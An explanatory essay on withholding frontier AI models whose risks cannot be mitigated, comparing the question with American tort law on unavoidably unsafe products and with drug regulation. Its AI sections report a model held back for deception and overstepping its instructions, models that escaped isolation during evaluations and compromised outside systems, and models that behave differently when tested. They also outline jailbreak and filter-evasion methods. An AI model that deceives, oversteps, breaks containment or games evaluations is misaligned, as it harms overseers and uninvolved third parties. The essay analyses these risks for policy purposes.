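# When a frontier AI model whose risks cannot be mitigated should stay off the market

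## What it means to keep a model off the market

A developer keeps an AI model off the market by deciding not to release it once it is finished, or by withdrawing it after release. Both are non-deployment decisions. OpenAI made one in September 2026 about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company's head of safety systems had described high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI's decision doesn't settle what standard a model should have to meet when nobody knows how to remove the fault. Courts and drug regulators have faced similar questions for decades about products that no manufacturer could make safe.

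A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level that exists. It may write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer on a user's behalf, so its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that has general output, can adapt to a wide range of tasks, and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, including later adjustments. The number of operations is fairly easy to check, but the threshold is fixed while the most capable models keep improving, so the legal category will gradually fill with models far below the frontier.

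The same statute gives an idea of the harm at issue. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

Deployment means making a model available for use, either externally, to customers or the public, or internally, to only the developer's own staff and systems. A model kept off the market can therefore still be in daily use by its developer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes how OpenAI separates research, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

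### Safeguards and the risk they leave

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a model. The harm may come from a user who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or from the model doing something its user did not authorise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey by an industry body of leading developers, covers measures against both and discusses their limits openly.

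Developers can apply some of these measures during training. They can remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from, but much of that material is also useful. Data on pathogens, for example, helps a model assist with vaccines but might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A model may also work out a dangerous method from general chemistry and other harmless knowledge left in the text. Alternatively, developers can train the model to refuse, by showing it examples of good refusals or rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This changes the model's behaviour but does not remove the underlying capability. A cleverly reworded request (a "jailbreak") can bring the capability out again, and so can further training, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples.

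Filters are separate from the model. Typically, a second AI model checks requests and answers and blocks any it classes as dangerous. Another kind of filter, the probe, needs less computing power and checks the first model's internal activity for warning patterns. Attackers evade filters by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. If the developer tightens the filter, it also blocks more honest users.

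Access limits determine who may use the model and what the model can access. A developer can check identities, reserve some abilities for approved customers, cut the model off from the internet, or require a person's consent before it runs code. Monitoring is meant to catch what the other measures miss. Software and human reviewers look for signs of misuse, or of a model exceeding its task. Human review is slow, and automated review uses computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

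Since each of these safeguards fails some of the time, developers use several at once. If three safeguards each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were independent, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But failures are seldom fully independent. A disguised request that gets past refusal training may well get past a filter too, when the filter is another language model trained on similar text.

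Attackers can also try again. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in its November update that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts would still fail about half the time against ten.

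Residual risk is the risk left after the developer has applied every available safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum describes early efforts to estimate it by combining tests of how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards with expert estimates of how many people would try, and how skilled and patient they would be. The expert estimates are closer to informed guesswork than the test results are, yet they may matter more for rare and very large harms. The Forum gives no general figure for how much residual risk is too much. It says this depends on "factors including the deployment context and the broader risk landscape".

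### Four reasons to call a risk unmitigable

People who say that a risk cannot be mitigated may mean quite different things, and the sensible response differs with the meaning.

People who say a model's risks cannot be mitigated may mean that no known technique works. The clearest example concerns a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and train away its refusals. The Frontier Model Forum lists safety mechanisms "that persist despite modification attempts" among the work still to be done. Such a claim may stop being true if someone finds a technique that works.

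A technique may also work without anyone being able to show that it does, so a developer might have a model that is safe enough but be unable to demonstrate it. The Forum concedes that the field lacks reliable methods for assessing whether training has given a model the intended goals. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, which makes testing harder still. In other dangerous industries, companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the Astra decision became public, called such documents "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

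A third possibility is that the technique works but ruins the product. Removing all dual-use knowledge from the training data would, in the Forum's words, "severely degrade model usefulness" in science, medicine and security. This is different from added expense, because a developer can pay for a fifth more computing or pass the cost on, but a research model that gives no information about pathogens is of no use to a vaccine laboratory at any price.

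Finally, developers may know how to build a safeguard but not have built it yet. Someone has to gather examples and train the filter, and a probe generally needs retraining for every new version of a model. "Unmitigable" is the wrong word for these risks, because more time and money would fix the problem, and a developer that releases the model anyway is choosing to keep its launch date rather than wait for the safeguard.

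GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like a case of unfinished work, based on OpenAI's account. EconoTimes reports that the company said it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But there is also doubt about how to verify that a problem has been fixed. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily cure the problem, and wanted evidence that an improvement holds beyond those tests.

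Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since no one would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is persuasive up to a point, but reliable brakes exist and the carmaker only has to fit them. It helps much less when nobody knows how to build a brake that always works and the choice is between this car and no car.

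### Between full release and none

Developers can usually withhold a model partly or for a limited time. The mildest option is to delay release, which makes sense while engineers are building a safeguard but achieves little if no one is working on one. Other developers may also catch up during the delay. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models, whose weights are published, less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025. After a long enough wait, a withheld model's marginal risk (the risk it adds to what other available models already cause) may be small, because others have released something similar.

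A developer can also release the model only to vetted users. The Frontier Model Forum describes rollouts that begin with small groups under strict monitoring agreements, then widen to verified businesses, credentialed researchers, and finally the public. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. Vetting is a good defense against malicious users, but it does much less about a model that oversteps its instructions, because the model will do so for honest customers too.

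A narrower product may work better for a model that oversteps its limits. The developer can sell the model without web access or permission to run code, which gives it fewer ways to overstep. The developer can also use the large model to train a specialised one, a process called distillation. The Forum gives the example of a model that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for biological weapons. It is unclear whether users could reconstruct the missing capability, and the developer would have to build and maintain a separate model for each field.

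A model kept for internal use is unavailable to customers but can still reach systems outside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during the company's own cybersecurity evaluations, in which models running with reduced safeguards broke out of their isolation. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others and had no part in the tests.

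The most drastic option is to delete the model's weights, which removes any chance that staff will misuse the model or that thieves will steal it. But deletion also deprives researchers of the best means of finding out what went wrong, and a developer that keeps the data and the training code can make a similar model again. Baronchelli advised slowing deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks, and deletion would hamper that research.

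The harm from a mistaken release depends heavily on how the model is released. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, and users only send it requests. The developer can add a filter overnight, close an account, or switch the model off, although switching it off does not undo what users have already done with it. Once others have copied published weights, the developer cannot delete the copies, update them, or see what anyone does with them, so the decision to publish has to be right the first time. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of Bengio's report, notes that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

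### Liability after harm, permission before sale

Tort law lets injured people sue those who injured them. Courts mostly judge a sale after the harm has occurred, and they usually award damages, a sum of money. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the seller of a defective product must pay even if it took all possible care.

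A product has a design defect when the fault lies in the plan for the whole product line rather than in the making of one item. Many American courts require the claimant to prove such a defect by showing a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer version that would have kept the product's usefulness at acceptable cost. This test is poorly suited to products that nobody can make safer, and comment k, a much-cited legal commentary from 1965, makes special allowance for some such products.

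In the United States, a company must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug. The company must supply the evidence, and the agency decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use.

The two systems differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. In a negligence or defect suit, the injured person ordinarily has the burden of proof, so the seller tends to win if no one can establish whether a safeguard worked. A drug sponsor in the same position tends to lose, because the burden of proof is on the sponsor. If a model's safeguards may work but can't be verified, the outcome could depend on which of these rules applies.

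Legislators and judges did not develop product liability law or drug regulation with such a model in mind. A damages suit requires a victim who can trace an injury to the product. A seller that loses must pay, but it can usually keep selling. Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, so it is a weak restraint on harms that could exceed that value. Drug regulators do act in advance, but they assess a substance with a stated use, after trials in people who agreed to take it. A general-purpose model has no single use to approve, its victims may be bystanders who never bought or used it, and, unlike a pill, it may behave differently when it is being tested.

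California's law on frontier models uses language close to that of negligence. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) declares that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the statute requires the largest developers to have safety frameworks, incident reporting, internal governance and whistleblower protections. The statute does not require them to obtain a licence before release.

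## Unavoidably unsafe products in tort law

Comment k is an explanatory note in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, so its restatements have no legal force until a court adopts them. The comment belongs to section 402A, which most state courts adopted in some form. That section imposes strict liability for physical harm on a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". Comment k makes an exception for "unavoidably unsafe products", which nobody yet knows how to make safe but whose benefits may justify selling them.

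### How the exception came about

Early drafts of section 402A covered only food. The drafters widened it to other products for intimate bodily use and then, in 1964, to any product. *Generic Product Risks* (Page, 1983) traces comment k to a debate at the Institute's 1961 meeting, where members worried about how the new rule would affect sellers of whiskey, cigarettes and drugs.

A member from New York moved to exempt prescription drugs. He argued that strict liability would tend to stifle medical research, as Justice Mosk (1988) later recounted in *Brown v. Superior Court*. William Prosser, the law professor in charge of the draft, thought there was a better case for exempting new, experimental and uncertain drugs, though he counted almost every prescription medicine on sale as experimental. The members voted against an exemption in the section itself, and then against one in the comments.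 Prosser wrote comment k anyway, and the Institute approved it with the rest of the section.

The members had given little thought to dangerous designs of any kind. *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) defends the legal scholar George Priest's conclusion that the members meant to help people injured by badly made items, such as tainted food. Priest found that 51 of the 54 examples in the comments involved manufacturing defects. Courts soon applied section 402A to products whose design made every unit dangerous, and they then had to use a brief note about drugs to settle a much larger question than anyone had debated in 1961.

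### What a seller has to show

The product must be impossible to make safe for its ordinary use "in the present state of human knowledge". Bistline (1987), writing for the Idaho Supreme Court in *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories*, took this to mean that the design is as safe as the best available testing and research permit. There must also be no feasible alternative that would, on balance, serve the same purpose with less risk. Judges look at what was possible when the seller distributed the product. If someone later develops a safer version, or new evidence tips the balance against the product, the seller has no protection for units it distributes from then on.

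Comment k applies only if the seller prepared the product properly. It can excuse a dangerous formula, but a contaminated batch remains subject to strict liability. Page discusses a 1960 California case in which a polio vaccine meant to contain only inactive virus also contained live virus, and the court held the maker liable without proof of carelessness.

The product must come with proper directions and warnings. A warning lets someone decide whether to accept the risk of a side effect that nobody can prevent. With most prescription drugs, the manufacturer warns the doctor, who is supposed to tell the patient. Judges disagree about what happens when a warning is missing. Bistline thought the seller might then be liable even if the claimant couldn't prove negligence. Two years earlier, Sabraw (1985) had argued for a California appeals court in *Kearl v. Lederle Laboratories* that "strict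 liability" for bad warnings was really negligence, because courts asked whether the maker knew or should have known of the danger. The California Supreme Court also required a known or knowable risk in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991).

Finally, the product must be "apparently useful and desirable", and its risk "known but apparently reasonable". Bistline read these phrases to require that the benefit, judged by its value and likelihood, clearly outweigh the harm, judged by its seriousness and likelihood. The word "apparently" protects a seller whose judgment was sound on the evidence available at the time but turned out to be wrong. It doesn't protect a seller who failed to look at the evidence, because the court treats every seller as knowing what experts in its field could have found out. In Idaho, the seller has to prove that its product meets the test.

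Comment k's main example is the Pasteur treatment for rabies. The vaccine quite often caused serious injury, but the disease was invariably fatal. This is an easy case because both the danger and the benefit were well understood, and the benefit was plainly greater. Page complains that the comment contains no criteria for harder cases, where the disease is milder or the vaccine works less often.

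The other example is a new or experimental drug, which is more like a new AI model or any other product with little track record. There has been too little time and opportunity to gather medical experience, so "there can be no assurance of safety", but the seller may still market the drug if "such experience as there is" justifies doing so. That permits a sale on little evidence, provided the evidence is favourable. It is much harder to read it as permitting a sale on no evidence, because there would be no experience to justify the sale.

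Courts differ on how much evidence a drug needs to qualify for comment k. In a 1984 case that Mosk summarises, Wisconsin's supreme court limited comment k to drugs that had reached the market without adequate testing because of urgent circumstances. On that reading, it would not protect a company that had time to run more tests and chose not to. Page raises the separate problem that Prosser's notion of an experimental drug also covered medicines on general sale. Patients in a clinical trial are closely supervised and have agreed to face unforeseeable risks, but people who buy medicines on general sale may not have agreed to those risks.

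### Which products qualify

In 1978 a county clinic in California gave four-month-old Elizabeth Kearl an oral polio vaccine containing live, weakened virus. About four weeks later she began to show signs of paralysis. Her mother had read an information sheet stating that the vaccine permanently crippled about one person for every four million vaccinations, counting close contacts of those vaccinated. A jury awarded $800,000. An appeals court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had let the jury apply strict liability to the vaccine's design without first deciding whether the vaccine was exempt from such liability.

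To decide that, the judge was to hear evidence without the jury and answer three questions about the time of distribution:

1. Was the product meant to provide an exceptionally important benefit, so that its availability was highly desirable?
2. Was its risk both substantial and unavoidable?
3. Did the public's interest in having the product available outweigh its interest in holding the maker strictly accountable?

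A substantial risk meant a risk of death or lasting disability, not of a rash. A risk was unavoidable if the maker had reduced it as far as science then allowed and no other product would have served the full intended purpose equally well.

An injected polio vaccine made from killed virus was available, and it had no known risk of causing paralysis. But it protected only the person who received it, while the oral vaccine also stopped that person from carrying the virus to others. Sabraw therefore thought a court could find that the injected vaccine was no true alternative. Elizabeth might well have been safer with the injection. Calling her injury unavoidable thus depended on defining the vaccine's purpose as controlling polio across the country, and a court that defined the purpose as protecting one child could have reached the opposite conclusion.

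The Idaho case also concerned a vaccine. Kevin Toner was three months old in 1979 when he received a combined vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus, and was left paralysed from the waist down. Severe reactions were expected in between one in 100,000 and one in 310,000 doses. A competitor had once sold a version made from fractions of the pertussis cell instead of whole cells. Early studies linked this version to fewer local reactions, such as swelling, but hadn't established that it caused fewer severe ones. The Food and Drug Administration later refused to relicense it.

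The jury rejected strict liability but found the manufacturer, Lederle, negligent and assessed damages of $1,131,200. Bistline understood the verdict to mean that Lederle should have investigated and developed the safer alternative. Lederle and its trade association wanted comment k to bar negligence claims too, but the court refused. It also declined to treat every drug as unavoidably unsafe, and told trial courts to decide case by case after hearing evidence. So a company may be liable for neglecting research that would have made its product safer, even if nobody can make the product safer at present.

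A year later, in *Brown*, California's highest court took the opposite view of who qualifies. The claimants were daughters of women who had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. Doctors had prescribed it for decades before researchers linked it to a form of vaginal cancer in the daughters. Mosk, writing for a unanimous court, exempted all prescription drugs from strict liability for their design, as long as the maker had prepared them properly and warned of dangers it knew of or could have discovered.

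The manufacturers had argued that DES could not be redesigned because it was a fixed chemical formula. Mosk doubted this, since a claimant might show that removing one component would have made the drug safer, or that a less harmful drug already existed. The exemption therefore rested on the public's interest in a supply of affordable drugs rather than on the absence of a safer design. Drugs, unlike lawnmowers, can relieve suffering or keep people alive.

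The court cited evidence that lawsuits had affected the supply of drugs. The maker of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had withdrawn it in 1983, when insurance cost almost as much as the drug earned. The price of a dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine had risen from 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 went into an insurance reserve. These figures are good evidence that litigation can raise prices and force products off the market, but weaker evidence against strict liability in particular, since, as Mosk acknowledged, almost every state was already applying the milder negligence standard. The court inferred that strict liability would make these effects worse. It expressed no opinion on whether the lost products had been good for public health.

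Mosk admitted that it seemed unjust to give the makers of thalidomide the same protection as the makers of penicillin, but separating them was difficult. Under Sabraw's test, a company would learn whether its drug was exempt only at a trial, perhaps many years after the sale. One judge might exempt a drug that another would not, and which of two drugs was better might depend on the patient. This uncertainty might lead companies to hold back useful drugs, which was the harm the exemption was meant to prevent.

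Some of this worry was justified. Ohio's supreme court adopted the case-by-case approach in 1988 but split over whether a whole-cell pertussis vaccine was unavoidably unsafe. The majority found that it was, while Douglas (1988), in *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc*, accepted the approach but dissented from that finding. A blanket exemption also has a drawback. Mosk and Sabraw both discuss an earlier federal case about a contraceptive pill that contained twice as much estrogen as another pill from the same company. The extra estrogen was dangerous and made the pill no more effective. This risk was about as avoidable as a drug risk can be, but under *Brown* the company would escape strict liability for it, though an injured woman could still sue for negligence.

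The Arkansas Supreme Court considered a similar claim in *West v. Searle & Co* (1991). Gari West had developed a benign liver tumour after taking Ovulen-28, a contraceptive made by Searle. The court adopted comment k as a defence that the manufacturer must prove, first by showing that no feasible, less risky design would do the same job. According to a summary of the case on JD Supra, a court should consider how much of the product's risk the alternative would avoid and compare the two designs' costs, benefits and relative safety. Relative safety matters because a substitute may remove one danger and introduce another. Bistline's opinion had named much the same factors.

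Searle eventually won without a trial in the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *West v. G.D. Searle & Co* (1994). Justice Brown dissented on the design claim, citing a retired Searle employee's testimony that the pill's estrogen levels were high. American courts have never settled the wider disagreement between case-by-case review and blanket immunity, which *Prescription Drugs and Design Defect Liability* (Lindenfeld and Tran, 2016) still treated as competing approaches.

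### Two meanings of "unavoidable"

Lawsuits over childhood vaccines led Congress to pass a law in 1986. For vaccines with proper warnings, it barred damages claims over "side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption*). In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a family could still argue that the manufacturer should have used a safer design.

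The Court held, by six votes to two, that it could not. The majority took the vaccine's design as given, so a side effect was unavoidable if it could still occur when the manufacturer had made that vaccine correctly and given proper warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a different design could always have avoided the side effect, so if claimants could sue over the choice of design, "the word 'unavoidable' would do no work", as the New York Times quoted him. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, wanted manufacturers to show that no feasible alternative design would have prevented the injury without compromising the vaccine's cost or usefulness. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Supreme Court Rules That Federal Vaccine Law Preempts All Design-Defect Claims*, the dissent treated "unavoidable" as a term Congress had borrowed from comment k.

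Scalia's argument is less decisive than it sounds. A different design can always avoid a given side effect, but it may make the vaccine useless or prohibitively expensive. On Sotomayor's reading, the word "unavoidable" would still cover side effects that could be avoided only in those ways. Justice Stephen Breyer joined the majority but thought the question was close on the wording alone.

The majority had better support in the rest of the statute. Scalia (2011) observed that the law provided for federal agencies to improve vaccine design and for manufacturers to fund a compensation programme for the injured. Agencies, rather than juries, were therefore responsible for asking whether a safer vaccine was possible, and victims had a source of money other than lawsuits. Without those arrangements, the majority's definition would let a manufacturer call a risk unavoidable merely because it had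 made the product according to its own design.

### Risks that nobody knew about

Comment k refers to a "known" risk, which suggests that it protects a company that knew its product would injure a few users, but not one that had no idea of the danger. Bistline rejected that reading because nobody can know all the side effects of a new, experimental drug. The risk known to the seller must therefore be the overall risk of using the drug, including the chance of unexpected side effects.

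European law separates the two situations more clearly. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Member states may, within limits, keep or adopt rules that deny the defence.

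Under the 1985 directive, the relevant moment was when the product entered circulation. The 2024 directive also covers the period when the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which includes any time the manufacturer can still supply software updates. Because the new directive counts software as a product, a software company can't rely indefinitely on the fact that a defect was unknown at launch.

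The European defence does not protect a company that knows of a danger but can't remove it. Page cites two American cases in which courts relied on comment k to find for suppliers of hepatitis-infected blood who had warned of the infection. By contrast, in 2001 an English court applying the 1985 directive held suppliers liable for blood carrying hepatitis C. They could not use the defence once the risk was known, even if no test could have identified the infected bags. A European manufacturer that can't fix a known danger has to argue instead that its product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and therefore not defective.

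Page would make American sellers strictly liable for the same risks that the European defence excuses. A smoker who has heard about cancer, or a doctor who has read a drug's label, can decide whether the benefit is worth the danger, but a patient injured by an unknown side effect had no such choice. By selling the drug, the company implied that the drug was reasonably safe, when it was not. Page treats this patient like someone hurt by a badly made bottle, whom the manufacturer must compensate even if it took every precaution.

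Page also expected a modest gain in safety. A company that suspects a danger without knowing its extent would have more reason to investigate if it had to pay for any resulting harm. But he gave little weight to the popular argument that companies should pay because they can spread the cost over all their customers. That argument applies to almost any product injury, so accepting it would make companies liable for nearly all of them.

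He acknowledged an obvious weakness in his proposal. Insurers can't price a danger that no one has imagined, and the eventual claims could be enormous because a dangerous design endangers everyone who uses the product.

Victor Schwartz, a products liability lawyer, defended comment k in a 1985 article that Bistline relied on heavily. Suppose a company knows that its drug may slightly impair vision, and the drug turns out to cause blindness. Schwartz saw little practical difference between this and a wholly unknown side effect, and thought it made no sense to impose liability for only one of them. He added that companies whose products can kill already face a very demanding standard under negligence law, and that liability for unknowable risks would discourage new drugs.

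The blindness example is a good objection to drawing the line at unknown risks, though Page would have held the company liable in both cases, since the patient had accepted only a slight impairment. Schwartz's stronger point is the effect on new drugs, but even if he was right, the injured patient still bears the harm for everyone else's benefit. Sabraw conceded that children like Elizabeth Kearl might "unfairly bear the burden" of keeping useful vaccines available, and the court saw much merit in having the government compensate them. Congress's 1986 scheme partly did this for vaccines, but most other products have no similar scheme.

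### Sales that comment k does not protect

If a product fails comment k's test because its dangers outweigh its benefits, the seller loses an exemption from strict liability, but an injured person must still prove that the product was defective. Comment k doesn't prohibit the sale or give courts the power to stop future sales. In California, a prescription drug keeps the exemption even if its risks outweigh its benefits, provided the company made it properly and warned of its risks.

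Section 6(c) of the Institute's later Restatement goes further for some drugs, treating them as defective if no informed doctor would prescribe them to any class of patients. Under the older law, the most direct challenge to an unjustified sale was a negligence claim that a reasonable company would not have sold the product at all. Page thought such a claim was possible in theory, but as of 1983 he knew of no court that had found a company negligent merely for selling a dangerous product.

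## Products that courts would say should not be sold at all

Category liability makes a company liable for selling a kind of product at all, even if no safer design exists. In an ordinary design claim, the injured person argues instead that the company should have made the product differently. Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, counted only three times that American courts had accepted category liability, and legislatures overrode all three decisions. A small exception survives for products that are both very dangerous and nearly useless, and some states apply a similar rule to prescription drugs.

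### Why most design claims need a safer alternative

In 1998 the American Law Institute published the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* to replace section 402A. Under section 2(b), a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks and the seller's failure to use that design "renders the product not reasonably safe".

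Suppose a circular saw without a guard cuts off someone's finger. The claimant, usually with an expert's help, describes a guard the manufacturer could have fitted when it sold the saw. As Toke explains in *Restatement (Third) of Torts and Design Defectiveness in American Products Liability Law* (1996), the jury then weighs the benefits of each version against its dangers. The guard has to make the saw safer overall, so one that saved fingers but injured just as many eyes would not be enough. The claimant doesn't have to build a prototype, and FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* notes that the alternative need not have been on sale, as long as an expert can testify that the company could reasonably have adopted it. The jury doesn't have to decide whether the public would be better off without saws.

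A plaintiff who claims that every above-ground swimming pool is too dangerous has no safer pool to compare it with. Comment d, part of the official commentary on section 2(b), rules out most claims of that kind. Alcohol, firearms and above-ground pools can be defective only on the usual grounds, such as a manufacturing flaw, a poor warning or the omission of a safer design. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the new Restatement, thought legislatures and agencies were better placed than courts to decide whether companies should distribute such products at all.

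### The exception for manifestly unreasonable designs

Under comment e, a court may make an exception and hold a seller liable without proof of an alternative design if the product's design is "manifestly unreasonable". This means the product is extremely dangerous and has so little use that no reasonable person who understood the risks would choose it.

The main illustration is an exploding cigar that a man buys from a novelty company and gives to his boss at an office party, where it sets fire to the boss's beard and burns his face. Even if no safer cigar would work as well as a prank, a jury could find the design defective because the joke is worth so little and the danger is so great that the company should not have marketed the cigar.

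The other example, a toy gun that fires hard rubber pellets, is less straightforward. If the court defines the product as a toy gun, guns that fire soft pellets or ping-pong balls are safer alternatives, and an ordinary claim may succeed. But some buyers may want hard pellets because they make the gun realistic. If the court defines the product as a realistic toy gun that fires hard pellets, no safer alternative can exist, and the claimant needs the exception. The definition of a product's purpose mattered in the same way in Elizabeth Kearl's polio vaccine case.

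Robert Habush, a claimants' lawyer, proposed the exception as an amendment at the Institute's 1994 meeting. Henderson and Twerski had written against this kind of liability, and Toke describes their acceptance of the exception as partly a concession to lawyers who thought the draft favoured manufacturers. Toke wanted the Institute to remove the exception. The drafters could cite no decision that applied such a rule, only passing remarks by judges, and they said little about which products it covered.

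Courts have since read the exception narrowly. James Parish was severely injured on a trampoline in 1999 and sued the manufacturer, Jumpking. According to the Iowa Supreme Court's opinion (Justia, 2006), he conceded that he had no alternative design to offer and argued that nobody could use a trampoline safely in a backyard. The court upheld a judgment for Jumpking that had been reached without a trial, according to Leagle. LexPlug's summary, *Parish v. Icon Health & Fitness, Inc*, quotes the court's view that judges should apply the exception sparingly and that a common product like a trampoline does not meet it. Parish might have lost even if he was right about the danger, since many people who know that trampolines cause injuries still want one.

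### Pools, handguns and asbestos

In May 1974 Gary O'Brien, 23, arrived uninvited at a private house and dived into an above-ground pool that held about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom, and his head hit it. One of his experts testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the latex used in in-ground pools, but admitted that he knew of no above-ground pool with any other lining. The manufacturer's expert thought the slipperiness made some dives safer, because a diver's hands would glide along the bottom and keep the head from hitting it. The trial judge let the jury consider only whether the warning was adequate. It was a decal that read "DO NOT DIVE" in half-inch letters. The jury put 85% of the blame on O'Brien, which barred him from recovering any damages.

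The plaintiff in *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983) won a new trial in the Supreme Court of New Jersey. The majority reasoned that a jury might find that the swimming pool's dangers outweighed its usefulness, even if nobody could make its bottom from another material. The jury could consider how likely and how serious injuries were, whether substitutes existed, and whether users could protect themselves by taking care. The court was more willing to excuse a product that met a critical need and could be designed only one way than it was to excuse a luxury. It accepted that the cost of injuries might persuade a manufacturer not to sell a product, even one the manufacturer had made as safe as possible.

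Justice Schreiber, who dissented in part, objected to letting juries judge a whole type of product. A verdict sets no precedent, so juries might reach opposite verdicts on above-ground pools. He thought a judge, however, could reasonably impose liability for toy guns that fired hard pellets, whatever warnings came with them, so he disagreed with the majority largely about who should decide. The majority replied that under his approach to design defects, a company whose product had no safer alternative could avoid liability by giving an adequate warning, however many people the product killed.

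New Jersey's legislature changed the rule in 1987. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Exemptions from liability* (2020), a seller is not liable for a defective design if no practical alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. A court can set that defence aside only if there is clear and convincing evidence that:

- the product is egregiously unsafe or ultra-hazardous;
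- ordinary users can't be expected to know its risks, or it threatens serious injury to people other than its users; and
- it has little or no usefulness.

A family pool would almost certainly fail the last of these conditions, because families swim in it. Federal courts still hold claimants to the ordinary rule. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a New Jersey claim that a court dismissed because the claimant, Vicente, had neither identified a reasonable alternative design nor weighed the product's risks against its usefulness.

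In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc.* (1985), Maryland's highest court considered a revolver that had worked as intended. A robber had used the gun, designed by the German company Rohm, to shoot Olen Kelley in the chest at the grocery store where he worked. The court rejected every existing theory of strict liability. The revolver was no more dangerous than consumers would expect, because they expect a handgun to fire bullets. The court thought risk should be weighed against usefulness only when a product had malfunctioned, and Maryland limited strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who owned or occupied land. Making handgun companies pay for every criminal shooting would also have conflicted with state laws that allowed people to have handguns for hunting, target practice and protecting their homes.

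The court then created a separate liability for "Saturday Night Specials", small, cheap, badly made handguns. Criminals liked them because they were easy to hide, but they were too inaccurate and unreliable for police work, sport or self-defence. Congress had restricted imports of such guns in 1968, which the court took as evidence that legislators saw little legitimate use for them. The court also repeated a magazine's allegation that a salesman for Rohm's American subsidiary had said he would be afraid to fire one of its guns. The victim of a criminal shooting with such a gun could now sue the manufacturer or any other business in the chain of sale, unless the victim had taken part in the crime. Because the term had no agreed definition, a jury would decide whether a gun was a Saturday Night Special, after the judge had checked that it had enough of the typical features.

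The decision is easier to defend than one covering all handguns would be, because people with lawful reasons to own a gun could buy a better one and would lose little if the cheap ones disappeared. Kelley was also a bystander who had never chosen to accept the risk.

Maryland's legislature ended this liability in 1988. Current state law still protects companies from strict liability when a third person uses a firearm criminally, unless they helped commit the crime or conspired in it (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Public Safety § 5-402*). Giffords, a gun-control group, says the legislature passed the rule to supersede *Kelley*. But the same act, which went to the state's voters that November, also banned the sale of certain handguns. The preamble to the State of Maryland's *An Act concerning handguns* (1988) declared that some handguns had "no legitimate socially useful purpose" and that only a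 ban would remove them. The act set up a board to publish a list of permitted handguns, and nobody may manufacture a handgun for sale in the state unless it is on the list (Maryland General Assembly, *Public Safety §5–406*). The legislature thus agreed with the court's opinion of these guns but replaced liability with a stricter measure, a ban.

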